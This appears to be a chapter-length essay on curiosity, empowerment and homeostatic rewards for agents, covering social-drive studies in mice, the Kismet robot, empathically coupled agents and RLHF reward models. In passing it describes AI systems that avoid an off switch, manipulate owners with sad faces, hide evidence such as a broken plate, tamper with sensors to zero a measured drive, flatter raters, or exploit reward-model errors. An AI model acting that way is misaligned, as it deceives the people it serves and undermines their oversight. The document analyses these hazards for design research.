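Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If p(θ) is the probability the agent gave to a hypothesis θ beforehand, and p(θ|D) its probability after seeing the data D, the gain is

IG = Σ p(θ|D) log[p(θ|D)/p(θ)]

with the sum taken over all the hypotheses. Suppose a mouse thinks a crumb is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Looking settles the matter and gains it 1 bit, if the logarithm is to base 2. Looking again gains it nothing. If it watches someone toss a coin that it knows to be fair, each result is unexpected, but its beliefs about the coin stay the same and the gain is zero.

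Rewarding information gain seems close to what we mean by curiosity, but keeping track of a probability for every hypothesis takes too much computation when the observations are camera images. The reward can also fade too soon. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, information gain is never larger than 1/N̂. Kolter and Ng had already shown that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour. After 100 visits, such a bonus is down to 0.01, while the uncertainty about a cell's average reward may still be around 0.1. The agent may therefore stop visiting a cell whose average reward is higher than its estimate.

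Learning progress is easier to compute but still awkward. An agent could keep an old copy of its model and compare its error with the current model's on each new observation, but when observations are random, the measured progress on a single observation can easily be negative even if the model has improved. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead train a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been. The reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the new model's actual error. They prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, assuming normally distributed noise and some further conditions.

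They tested the method with a car in a valley as the agent and measured how many combinations of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers, much like the remote control in the maze.

| Bonus | Share visited without noise | Share visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
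| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's summary | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

The collapse of Pathak's method is the clearest result. Learning progress's lead over disagreement under noise might be luck, because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. Without noise, learning progress explored less than the two best methods, so a designer who knows that a robot's surroundings are predictable may do better with an older method.

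In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. The learning-progress bonus fell as the agent became familiar with the early rooms and jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar part of the game. This is useful in a long-term reward, because nobody has to lower it when there is nothing left to learn or raise it when something changes.

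An agent rewarded for learning progress has no reason to keep watching a noisy television, but it can still earn rewards by making steady progress on something useless, such as memorising a telephone directory. If it forgot the directory between readings, it could earn the same reward repeatedly.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next, and only indirectly concerns learning. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action A can carry about its next state S′:

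E = max I(A; S′)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

The mouse is back in its corridor of three cells, now closed at both ends, and can move left, move right or stay. From the middle cell it can reach three cells, so its empowerment is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. It should therefore go to the middle and stay there, even though nothing there is new, because its empowerment there is still 1.58 bits on the thousandth visit.

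This mouse isn't attracted to static, because nothing it does affects the pixels, but it is attracted to a working remote control. With 100 channels to choose from, the mouse has about 6.6 bits of control as long as it can reach the remote. It also has a lasting reason to avoid a locked cage or an off switch, because both reduce its options.

The methods differ most clearly if we imagine putting the mouse in front of various screens.

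| Reward for | Blank screen | Static | Endless new films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen images (exact counts) | Fades | Lasts | Lasts |
| Error in predicting the next image | Fades | Lasts | Lasts while the films are hard to predict |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Fades slowly | Lasts while the images look unfamiliar |
| Information gain or learning progress | Fades | Soon gone | Lasts while the mouse is learning |
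| Empowerment | None | None | None, unless the mouse can choose the film |

The last column would be a problem for most designers, because a mouse that learns from every film is doing exactly what it is rewarded for but isn't looking for cheese.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

The same methods have reappeared in language model training. A common way to teach a model to reason is to have it write many solutions to a mathematics problem, then automatically check the final answers and reward the correct ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the intermediate steps receive no reward, so the model has to produce a complete correct solution by chance before it can learn anything. Models also tend to settle on a few ways of solving problems early in training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists attempts to prevent this with count-like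 bonuses, random network distillation and measures of difference in meaning.

It is hard to say when two solutions are the same. If any change of wording counts as a difference, every solution is new. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried grouping solutions more coarsely, by a numerical summary of their text, but most fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so almost nothing counted as new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures novelty from the model's own internal activity, partly to avoid the extra networks that random network distillation requires.

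Dai and colleagues chose a simpler measure. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and their bonus B is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. An answer that the model found unlikely therefore earns more. Used alone, this could reward strange and incorrect text, so they limit it:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that can change during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 3 and ω = 1. With the bonus, a correct answer might earn 1.1 if the model thought it likely and 1.33 if the model thought it very unlikely. A wrong answer might earn −0.9 if the model was confident in it and −0.67 if the model thought it unlikely, so even the most novel wrong answer earns less than any right one.

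They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The average score rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. The size of the gain depended on how they withdrew the bonus. Keeping its weight constant gave an average of 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing it gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, and the best result came from keeping the bonus strong at first and then removing it abruptly.

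A gain of 2.4 points is modest, and the results table doesn't show how much scores varied across training runs. On the two harder sets, which come from a competition with 30 problems a year, the improvement is less than one extra problem on average. A more interesting side effect is that the bonus kept the model from gradually becoming as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which happened under ordinary training.

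Some other designs restrict what counts as novel. *Count Counts* (2025) excludes any code the model writes while solving a mathematics problem and ignores isolated spikes in the bonus, to prevent aimless exploration. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few very unlikely words can't dominate the reward. These rules depend on the designers' judgements about which kinds of novelty are worth having, because those judgements can't be derived from the novelty measure.

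The bonus in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) goes only to correct answers and compares them with one another. It also measures novelty against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. A measure based on the current model would drift as the model learned, weakening the pressure for variety. But freezing the copy also removes the fading that makes most novelty rewards manageable, because a solution method that was unusual for the old model stays unusual however often the new one uses it. The bonus therefore depends mostly on the correctness requirement to stay useful.

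### Internal rewards without a level to defend

Yoshida and colleagues point out that novelty rewards resemble homeostatic ones because the agent computes both internally. They see the two as complementary, since novelty can help a hungry agent find food. Both depend on the agent's state, but they work differently.

Learning progress comes closest to being a form of drive reduction. If e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are a mouse's errors about a room after each visit, its rewards add up to

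(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … = e₀ − e_final

Rewarding an agent for reducing its own error looks just like Hull's drive-reduction theory, with ignorance in place of hunger. The total reward a mouse can get from learning about a room can never exceed its initial error about that room.

The two rewards differ when the mouse walks into an unfamiliar room. Suppose it can predict everything in its own room, so its error there is 0, and its error in a new room starts at 1. If its drive were its current prediction error, entering the new room would give a reward of −1, and studying the room until the error fell to 0 would give +1. With any discounting, the immediate loss would outweigh the later gain, so the mouse should stay at home. Learning progress is the drop in the mouse's error about the same room from before learning to after, so entering gives 0 and studying gives +1. The mouse therefore has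 a reason to go in, and then to move on to the next unfamiliar room.

Hunger also returns without any change in the outside world, because the body uses energy. The mouse's knowledge of a room doesn't decrease unless the mouse forgets. The mouse may stop exploring because it has nothing left to learn, but it has no preferred amount of learning to maintain, so it would never be satiated if there were always another room to explore.

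### Giving novelty a preferred level

Daniel Berlyne argued in *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) that animals seek a moderate level of stimulation. They look for something new when there is too little and return to what they know when there is too much. This would fit Butler's finding that confinement made monkeys more eager to look out.

A study of infants seems to support the idea. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of simple events, such as objects appearing from behind boxes. They used a statistical model to estimate how surprising each event should be, given the events before it. Infants were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising than when it was in between.

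This doesn't establish that infants have a setpoint for surprise, because learning progress predicts much the same pattern. Infants can learn nothing from an event they already expect, and perhaps little from one that seems to follow no rule. If infants regulate their stimulation, a very dull hour should shift their preference towards surprising events, and a very exciting hour should shift it towards predictable ones. If they follow learning progress, their preference should instead depend on what they have learned about those particular events. Butler's results with monkeys favour regulation, but they concern light and lively scenes rather than the predictability of a sequence.

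Writing a preferred level into a machine is easy, and the robot head Kismet had a stimulation drive that worked this way, but choosing what to regulate is harder. Suppose a designer sets a mouse's preferred prediction error at 0.2 and its drive at the square of the distance from that level. The television, with its constant error of 0.25, gives a drive of only 0.0025, and turning down the contrast slightly could bring the error to 0.2 and the drive to zero. A setpoint for prediction error therefore stops the mouse from seeking endless surprise but doesn't get it away from the static. A setpoint for the rate of learning would, because the mouse learns nothing from static.

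In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Homeostatic Regulation* (2018), Ildefons Magrans de Abril and Ryota Kanai combined curiosity with a second term, based on animals' tendency to keep certain critical quantities within bounds. They reported that agents with the extra term gained more information overall in a complex simulated environment. This suggests that regulation can make curiosity more effective. But they judged success by the information gained, so the result doesn't show how much information would be enough.

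### Why not stay in a dark room?

Friston's free-energy theory has the opposite problem. If organisms act to minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. People and animals don't do this, and critics have cited this "dark-room problem" as evidence against the theory.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the room. An animal that normally moves around and eats would find prolonged darkness and starvation very surprising. If surprise equals drive, as Keramati and Gutkin proposed, a mouse in the room becomes more surprised as it gets hungrier, and has to leave to reduce its surprise.

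That explains why the mouse goes out for food, but not why it doesn't come straight back. Harlow's and Butler's monkeys explored without being hungry. Saying that monkeys expect a certain amount of variety, so that monotony surprises them, only gives a preferred level of stimulation another name, and we still have to explain where it comes from. The earlier objection to a "manipulation drive" applies here too.

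A later reply is that an agent planning to avoid surprise in future may have to explore now, just as someone might look round a new house in daylight to avoid falling down the stairs at night. Friston and his colleagues therefore have agents choose actions by their "expected free energy", which includes a term for the information an action is expected to bring. This term makes agents explore, but Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future. They argue that the most natural extension of the theory to future events discourages exploration. If they are right, Friston and his colleagues have added an information-gain bonus to the theory, much as an engineer would.

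It is also possible that dark rooms are rare. Berseth and colleagues (2021), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for keeping their observations familiar in environments that were constantly changing. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling whatever the player does, so an agent has to keep clearing them to keep the screen familiar. The agents learned such skills without any reward for playing well. This is a good answer for an animal surrounded by weather and predators, but it is less help in designing a robot for a quiet flat, where the robot may be able to keep its observations familiar by doing nothing.

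### An end or a means

Whether novelty should be valued for its own sake depends partly on whose purposes we consider. The curious Mario agent pursued novelty as an end because it had no other reward, while its designers wanted to find out whether it would learn useful skills. In Singh and colleagues' box experiment, the agents likewise had a built-in liking for boxes, but the search selected it because it eventually led to food.

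Good evidence supports treating novelty rewards as temporary when the designer has a definite task. The count bonus has theoretical guarantees because it helps an agent find other rewards. The bird no longer benefited from a novelty bonus once it could plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, and in Dai and colleagues' experiment a bonus that never faded produced no average gain. The agent that jumped over skulls shows what can happen when a bonus outlasts the useful discoveries. A designer can reduce the bonus over time or, in some cases, use reward shaping to remove its lasting effect on behaviour.

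The case for treating novelty as an end is stronger when nobody knows what the agent will have to do later. Pathak and colleagues first trained an agent in one maze using only curiosity, then gave it the task of finding a vest in another maze with different walls. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent trained from scratch with both curiosity and the reward for finding the vest. One could likewise train a household robot on curiosity first in simulation, where it would not break any real plates.

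The choice is harder once the robot is in a real home. If its designers remove the bonus completely, the robot may never notice that the owner has moved the charger. Learning progress is the most promising bonus to leave in place, because it falls when the robot knows the home and rises again when something changes. But a robot can learn a great deal by reading its owner's letters, and learning progress doesn't measure whether she would mind.

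## Social contact and other agents' needs as regulated variables

There is now good evidence, at least in mice, that one social reward, the company of others, depends on an internal level. The comparison of hunger with approval assumed that social rewards had no such level. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to the cloth mother after a separation, which hinted at one, but their behaviour couldn't show whether anything in the brain tracked how long they had been without her.

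### A need for company in mice

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied adult mouse sisters that had lived together since weaning. They chose females because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse. The researchers isolated one mouse and left its sister with the group. On the first, third and fifth days, they brought the two together for ten minutes and timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching, sniffing and grooming the other.

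If the need for company works like hunger, it should grow with time alone and fade during contact, and in mice it did both. The longer the mice had been alone, the more contact they sought, until the effect levelled off at about five days. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over those five days. Isolation didn't make the mice more interested in objects such as a rubber toy mouse, or more anxious in standard tests, so the effect seems specific to company.

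Liu and colleagues then recorded from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger and thirst. One set of neurons there was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when its cagemate returned. A second set did the opposite. The researchers altered some of these neurons so that light would switch them on. Switching on the first set made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the chamber where these neurons were switched on, which suggests that the state is unpleasant. Switching on the second set made isolated mice less eager for contact.

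The second set connects directly to the first, and about 80% of its neurons are inhibitory, so company probably quiets the isolation neurons through this connection. The arrangement resembles the paired neurons that control hunger and fullness. However, suppressing the second set during a reunion didn't prolong the mice's interest, which fits this explanation less well. The method may have missed many of those neurons, or the brain may have another signal that the animal has had enough company.

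The need for social contact also interacts with hunger. Isolated mice lost weight, and stimulating the connections from the isolation neurons to a region that controls appetite made mice eat less. Thirst similarly lowers the value of food in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

To find out what the isolated mice were missing, the researchers kept mice for three days behind a perforated divider that let them hear and smell their cagemates but not touch them. These mice later sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Blind mice showed the same need as sighted mice of the same strain. A drug that dulls the sense of touch made isolated mice take longer to be satisfied.

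In a test based on Harlow's work, isolated mice were less interested in a cagemate after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with artificial fur. The same number of runs through a bare plastic tunnel had no such effect. In a recording during similar runs, soft touch reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons, although the researchers had identified only 15 of them.

Touch therefore seems to be what these mice regulate, or at least what their brains measure. The furry tunnel fooled the mice if touch is only a sign of company, as sweetness is a sign of calories, but not if touch is the need itself. An animal can detect from its energy stores that a sweetener didn't supply the expected calories, but Liu and colleagues' experiments don't identify any later signal from which a mouse could learn that it had spent the day with a tunnel.

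Neither reading involves approval. A person's relatives may hug her while disapproving of everything she does, and strangers who have never met her may admire her work. A robot with a copy of this circuit would seek contact after a long time alone, and a soft blanket might satisfy it.

The results may not hold equally for all mice, let alone for people. The need was strong in one of the six strains tested and weak in two others. Mice of another, moderately sensitive strain showed no preference for the soft tunnel, so touch may matter less to them. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of too much company. Switching on the second set of neurons in mice that lived in a group didn't make them withdraw.

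### Contact as something to learn from

A need could trigger fixed behaviour without producing a reward that an animal learns from. Solié, Girard and colleagues (2022), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning*, tested whether mice learn from social contact as a reward. They isolated male mice for a week and then gave them a lever that opened a door for seven seconds. An unfamiliar young mouse was behind the door, on the other side of a grid. Most of the isolated mice learned to press the lever.

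The researchers recorded dopamine neurons during the training. Early on, 38% of the neurons fired more while the stranger was accessible and 18% fired more at the lever press. After training, about 17% fired more during access and 33% at the press. The response had moved to the event that predicted contact, much as value spread backwards from the cheese in the corridor. The researchers then made the lever work only half the time. When the door unexpectedly failed to give access, firing dipped about two to six seconds after the press, as one would expect of a reward prediction error.

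Suppressing the dopamine neurons during contact also affected learning. Untreated mice pressed the lever more over the following days, but on average the treated mice did not. *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* reports a similar signal when mice expected contact with pups, so the signal isn't limited to meeting strangers through a grid.

Yoshida and colleagues cite studies by Liu's and Solié's groups as a reason to extend homeostatic reinforcement learning to social rewards. The combination is promising, but neither study tests the drive formula. Prediction errors are not enough to support it, because any reward can produce them, including one that never loses its value. Solié's group isolated all its mice before the lever task, so the results can't show whether contact is worth less to a mouse that has had plenty of it.

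Some of the reward may also have come from novelty. The mice met a new stranger every day, and in a separate test the overall dopamine response faded over three meetings with the same animal. Liu's isolated mice had a weaker preference for strangers than mice living in a group, so the two studies may have examined partly different rewards.

A better test would put a familiar cagemate behind the door and compare mice kept alone for different lengths of time. If the reward is a fall in drive, the dopamine response to unexpected contact should be larger after five days alone than after one, and it should shrink during a long session.

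### A robot that could be lonely

Engineers gave a robot a social need long before anyone found these neurons. *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (Breazeal, 1998) describes the robot head later known as Kismet, which had cameras behind its eyes and movable eyebrows and ears. Cynthia Breazeal wanted it to learn from people as an infant learns from a parent, so people had to pay it enough attention without overwhelming it.

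Each of Kismet's drives was a number that could vary from large negative to large positive values, with a preferred range in the middle. If nobody came near, the social drive rose above that range, to the "lonely" end, and the robot favoured behaviour that would bring it face to face with someone. If a person stimulated it too much, the drive fell below the range and the robot favoured behaviour that would make the person back off. The stimulation drive, which toys could satisfy, had the same three zones.

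The drives also influenced simulated emotions, which controlled the robot's face. A person who saw it looking sad or frightened could do more or less in response, as a mother adjusts her play to her baby's expression. Most social needs have to be met through someone else's behaviour, and the robot regulated its drives partly in this way.

Each of Kismet's drives, emotions and behaviours was a unit that added up its weighted inputs and became active when the total passed a threshold. A high social drive made the robot more likely to seek people because the designer had connected that drive to that behaviour. The drives were not yet rewards. Breazeal left the details of learning to later papers, but she wanted the robot to learn to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives.

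An agent with a social drive can learn to influence people so that they satisfy it, as a hungry baby does by crying. This is harmless as long as what satisfies the drive is also good for the person. But a household robot might learn that a sad face keeps its owner from leaving for work. A preferred range of social contact limits this problem, because the robot will let its owner leave once it has had enough company. A robot that earned a reward of 10 for every minute of attention would still try to keep its owner at home.

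The range was a design choice, like the target of ten compliments a day in the earlier example. But Breazeal chose it to keep interaction at a level the robot could learn from, so one could measure how well a robot learns under different ranges and keep the best. The range applied to how much people stimulated the robot, not to their opinion of it, so someone who stood in front of it and complained at a moderate volume might have kept stimulation within the range.

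### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Instead of giving a machine a social need of its own, a designer can make another agent's needs count as part of its drive. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tried this with simulated agents. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added agents that had to work out their partner's state from its outward expression. The reward in both is the fall in drive, multiplied by a scaling constant β:

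r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

For coupled agents, the drive is

D = D_own + wD_partner

where w is the weight of the partner's drive. They set it to 0.5.

The first task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot get food itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that has the food, training each 20 times.

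| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive affects its reward | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

Only the agents whose reward included the partner's drive learned to help, and the formula explains why. Low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy about 0.05, so eating when low gives a reward of 2.94, leaving out β. Feeding a low partner gives half of that, or 1.47. If both are low, the agent should eat first. Once its own energy is high, passing food gains 1.47 but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29, so it should help. An agent that sees its partner's state and looks one step ahead would help a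 low partner at any weight on the partner's drive above 0.1.

With a weight of zero, an agent that passes food gives it up and gains nothing in return. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is then always the best action, so the failure of the first two conditions follows from the set-up. The experiment still usefully tests the common intuition that an agent will help once it understands that someone is in need. Seeing the partner's state made no difference to agents with no reason to change it, but it let the coupled agents target their help better.

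Yoshida and Man conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need coupling in order to help. This seems right for their tasks but too strong in general. An uncoupled agent that always eats has a constant drive and receives zero reward at every step, so it loses nothing when its partner starves and the run ends. If it received a point for every step the run lasted, it would have a selfish reason to keep its partner alive.

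In the second task, the partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so the other agent has to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy has a setpoint of 0 and falls by 0.003 per step, and a portion of food restores 0.1. The drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. The run ends if either agent's energy rises above 1 or falls below −1.

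With a weight of 0.5, an agent at an energy level of −0.5 earns 9 for eating a portion of food and 4.5 for giving it to an equally hungry partner. Feeding the partner becomes the better choice only when the partner's deficit is about twice the agent's own. No internal level determines that ratio. A designer who wants a robot to put its owner first has to choose a weight above 1.

In the third task, both agents can move around a field and feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and random accidents occasionally put an agent in this state. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetched food for an immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to help in this task either, even though each might need rescuing, which could give selfish agents a reason to trade favours.

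### Reading a partner's state from its face

In all these tasks, the simulation gave the partner's true energy level to the agent or its reward. In the 2025 study, each agent also had an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, so an agent could learn to infer energy from expressions by observing its own, then apply what it had learned to its partner.

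On the five-square task, runs averaged 295 to 368 steps when the agent could only observe its partner's expression or an estimate based on it. A partner that started at its setpoint and got no food would last 333 steps, so these agents gave little or no effective help. With affective empathy and a trained reader, runs averaged 2,147 steps. With full empathy, they averaged 2,625 steps when the agent observed the raw expression and 2,812 when it observed the estimated energy.

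Training the reader clearly mattered under full empathy, since without it the averages fell to 1,125 and 1,182. Under affective empathy the average fell to 1,628, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure that training made a difference. Surprisingly, even untrained readers helped. Yoshida and Man suspect that this has to do with energy being a continuous quantity. Even a random network's output may happen to rise and fall with the partner's hunger.

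The method relies on the two agents having the same kind of body and the same expressions. A robot can't learn what a hungry person looks like by watching its own face when its battery is low. It would need examples that people had labelled, which raises many of the same difficulties as using human ratings as a reward.

### Feeding the partner or fooling the sensor

Coupling doesn't encourage an agent to create problems so that it can solve them, unlike rewarding a robot for thanks. A robot that received a reward of 10 for each thank-you could repeatedly hide its owner's keys and then find them. A coupled agent gains nothing by letting its partner go hungry before feeding it, just as the mouse gained nothing by getting hungrier before a meal.

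This protection applies to the partner's state as the agent measures it, which may differ from its real state. If a partner always looks 0.6 worse off than it is, the agent will keep feeding it until it looks satisfied, and its energy will then be 0.6 above the setpoint. A partner that hides its hunger by the same amount will stay 0.6 below it. Neither could happen in Yoshida and Man's simulations, because the partner had no control over its expression.

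The agent might also interfere with the reading. Suppose a robot estimates its owner's state from a camera, and its software records a drive of zero when she is out of view. If her energy is −0.8, her drive is 0.64, and reducing it to zero would earn the robot 32 units of reward once the weight and β are applied. One portion of food would earn 7.5, and it would take eight portions to earn the full 32. The robot could earn all 32 at once by turning its head away, sending her out of the room or covering the lens.

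Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't reduce the effect of a partner's hunger by moving or looking away, because their coupling has no term for distance or attention. The results therefore show that coupled agents help when helping is the only way to relieve the shared drive, but not what they would do if they could also walk away, as a physical robot usually can.

One remedy is for the robot to keep estimating its owner's hunger while she is out of sight, raising the estimate at the rate at which people normally get hungry. The robot would then gain nothing by leaving the room. But the estimate has to be right on average, for the same reason that an animal's estimate of the effect of food does. If it rose too slowly, the robot would again do better by staying away. If the robot could adjust the estimate through learning, the designer would have to ensure that it learned from what it later saw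 and not from the reward the estimate produced.

Coupling a robot's reward to its owner's needs leaves out her opinion of the robot, even if the robot reads those needs perfectly. This coupling is closer to what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which he distinguishes from a reward for being approved of. A robot coupled only to its owner's hunger would bring lunch into her study after she had told it to stay out, because its reward doesn't depend on her annoyance. A designer could add annoyance as another regulated variable, with a setpoint of zero. The robot would then avoid annoying her, but it would have no reason to do anything she would admire, and it would have a good reason to hide things that would annoy her, such as a broken plate.

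## Approval taken from human ratings

A designer can reward a machine for a kind of approval by asking people to judge its work. Companies that build chatbots do this on a large scale, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and these scores serve as the reward while the language model learns.

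### From choices to scores

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. Engineers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A difference of 0 means raters are evenly split, a difference of 1 means 73% prefer A, and a difference of 3 means 95% do. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

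Suppose raters see the same answer with and without an opening compliment, and prefer the flattering version 60% of the time. The best-fitting difference in reward is the one for which σ gives 0.6, which is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the network generalises from these choices, a compliment will add about 0.41 to the reward every time. Without some restraint, the language model should learn to flatter everyone, even though raters preferred the plain answer 40% of the time.

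This scale measures agreement among raters, which is easy to mistake for strength of feeling. A tidier layout that 99% of raters slightly prefer is worth 4.6, while a vital warning about a medicine is worth 0.41 if so few raters see its importance that only 60% choose the answer containing it. A language model rewarded on this scale would drop the warning if it had to choose between the two.

The scale also has no fixed zero, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. No number of ratings can therefore show whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 102. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) handles this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting language model averages 0. This makes different reward models comparable, but a score of 0 then means only that an answer scores the same as the starting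 model's average, which may not be good enough.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit to the ratings unchanged, so the ratings don't determine where zero lies. This is harmless if the language model gives exactly one answer to each question, because the constant changes the total equally whatever the model does. It matters once the agent can influence how many answers are scored. A chatbot that averages 2 per reply has a reason to prolong the conversation, but subtracting 4 from every score makes its average −2 and gives it a reason to end the conversation.

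Even a well-chosen zero wouldn't give the agent a stopping point. A setpoint makes the fourth mouthful of food less rewarding than the first, but the reward model adds 0.41 for a compliment however many the user has already had. Ratings of whole conversations could in principle supply a limit, because people might find the tenth compliment cloying and the reward model could learn to score it lower. But that limit would reflect how patient the raters were at the time, and would cover only the kinds of excess they had been shown.

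### The penalty for moving away from the original model

Engineers commonly restrain the search by penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model then maximises

average reward − λD

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute D, take each answer the new model gives, find the logarithm of how many times more probable it is than under the original model, and average over the new model's answers. The best policy has a simple form. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

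We can apply this to the compliment, leaving everything else about the answers equal.

| Flattering answers at the start | Raters who prefer flattery | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 40% | 86% | 14% |

With the stronger penalty, the model in the first row stops at 60%, so the penalty does set a limit of sorts. The last row shows that this limit depends on how often the model flattered before. Most raters in that row dislike flattery, but the strongly penalised model still flatters in 86% of its answers because it used to flatter in 90%.

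The penalty is somewhat like a drive, since it grows with distance from a preferred point. But that point is how the model happened to answer before this stage of training, and the penalty doesn't depend on how much approval the model has already received.

The penalty also restrains some behaviours much more than others. If a model already flatters half the time, the penalty for flattering all the time is at most 0.69λ per answer. The penalty for always giving an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million chance is 13.8λ. The penalty is therefore good at preventing strange text that happens to fool the reward model, but much less effective at preventing a common bad habit from becoming constant.

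### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model predicts human ratings imperfectly, and a language model trained against it will learn to exploit its errors. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The problem was well known by 2022, but measuring it was expensive because it required so many human ratings.

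Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human raters by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one.

They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves were

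best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, best-of-n improves the answers until d reaches 5, and by d = 10 they are no better than at the start. The researchers proposed the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

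Gao and colleagues give two main reasons why true quality improves and then declines. Part of any high score is luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects lucky errors. If errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. This can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the decline mostly to answers that no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it adds nothing.

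Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The distance penalty made the language model stop earlier on the same curve, but at any given distance the large model's score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A simple quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

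These experiments don't measure flattery. They treat the judge's scores as correct by definition, so a reward model can only go wrong by failing to predict them. But a reward model that predicted every human rater perfectly would still give 0.41 for the compliment. Gao and colleagues call treating the scores as correct their main limitation, because real raters sometimes choose what only appears to be what they want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

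### How far a set of ratings can be trusted

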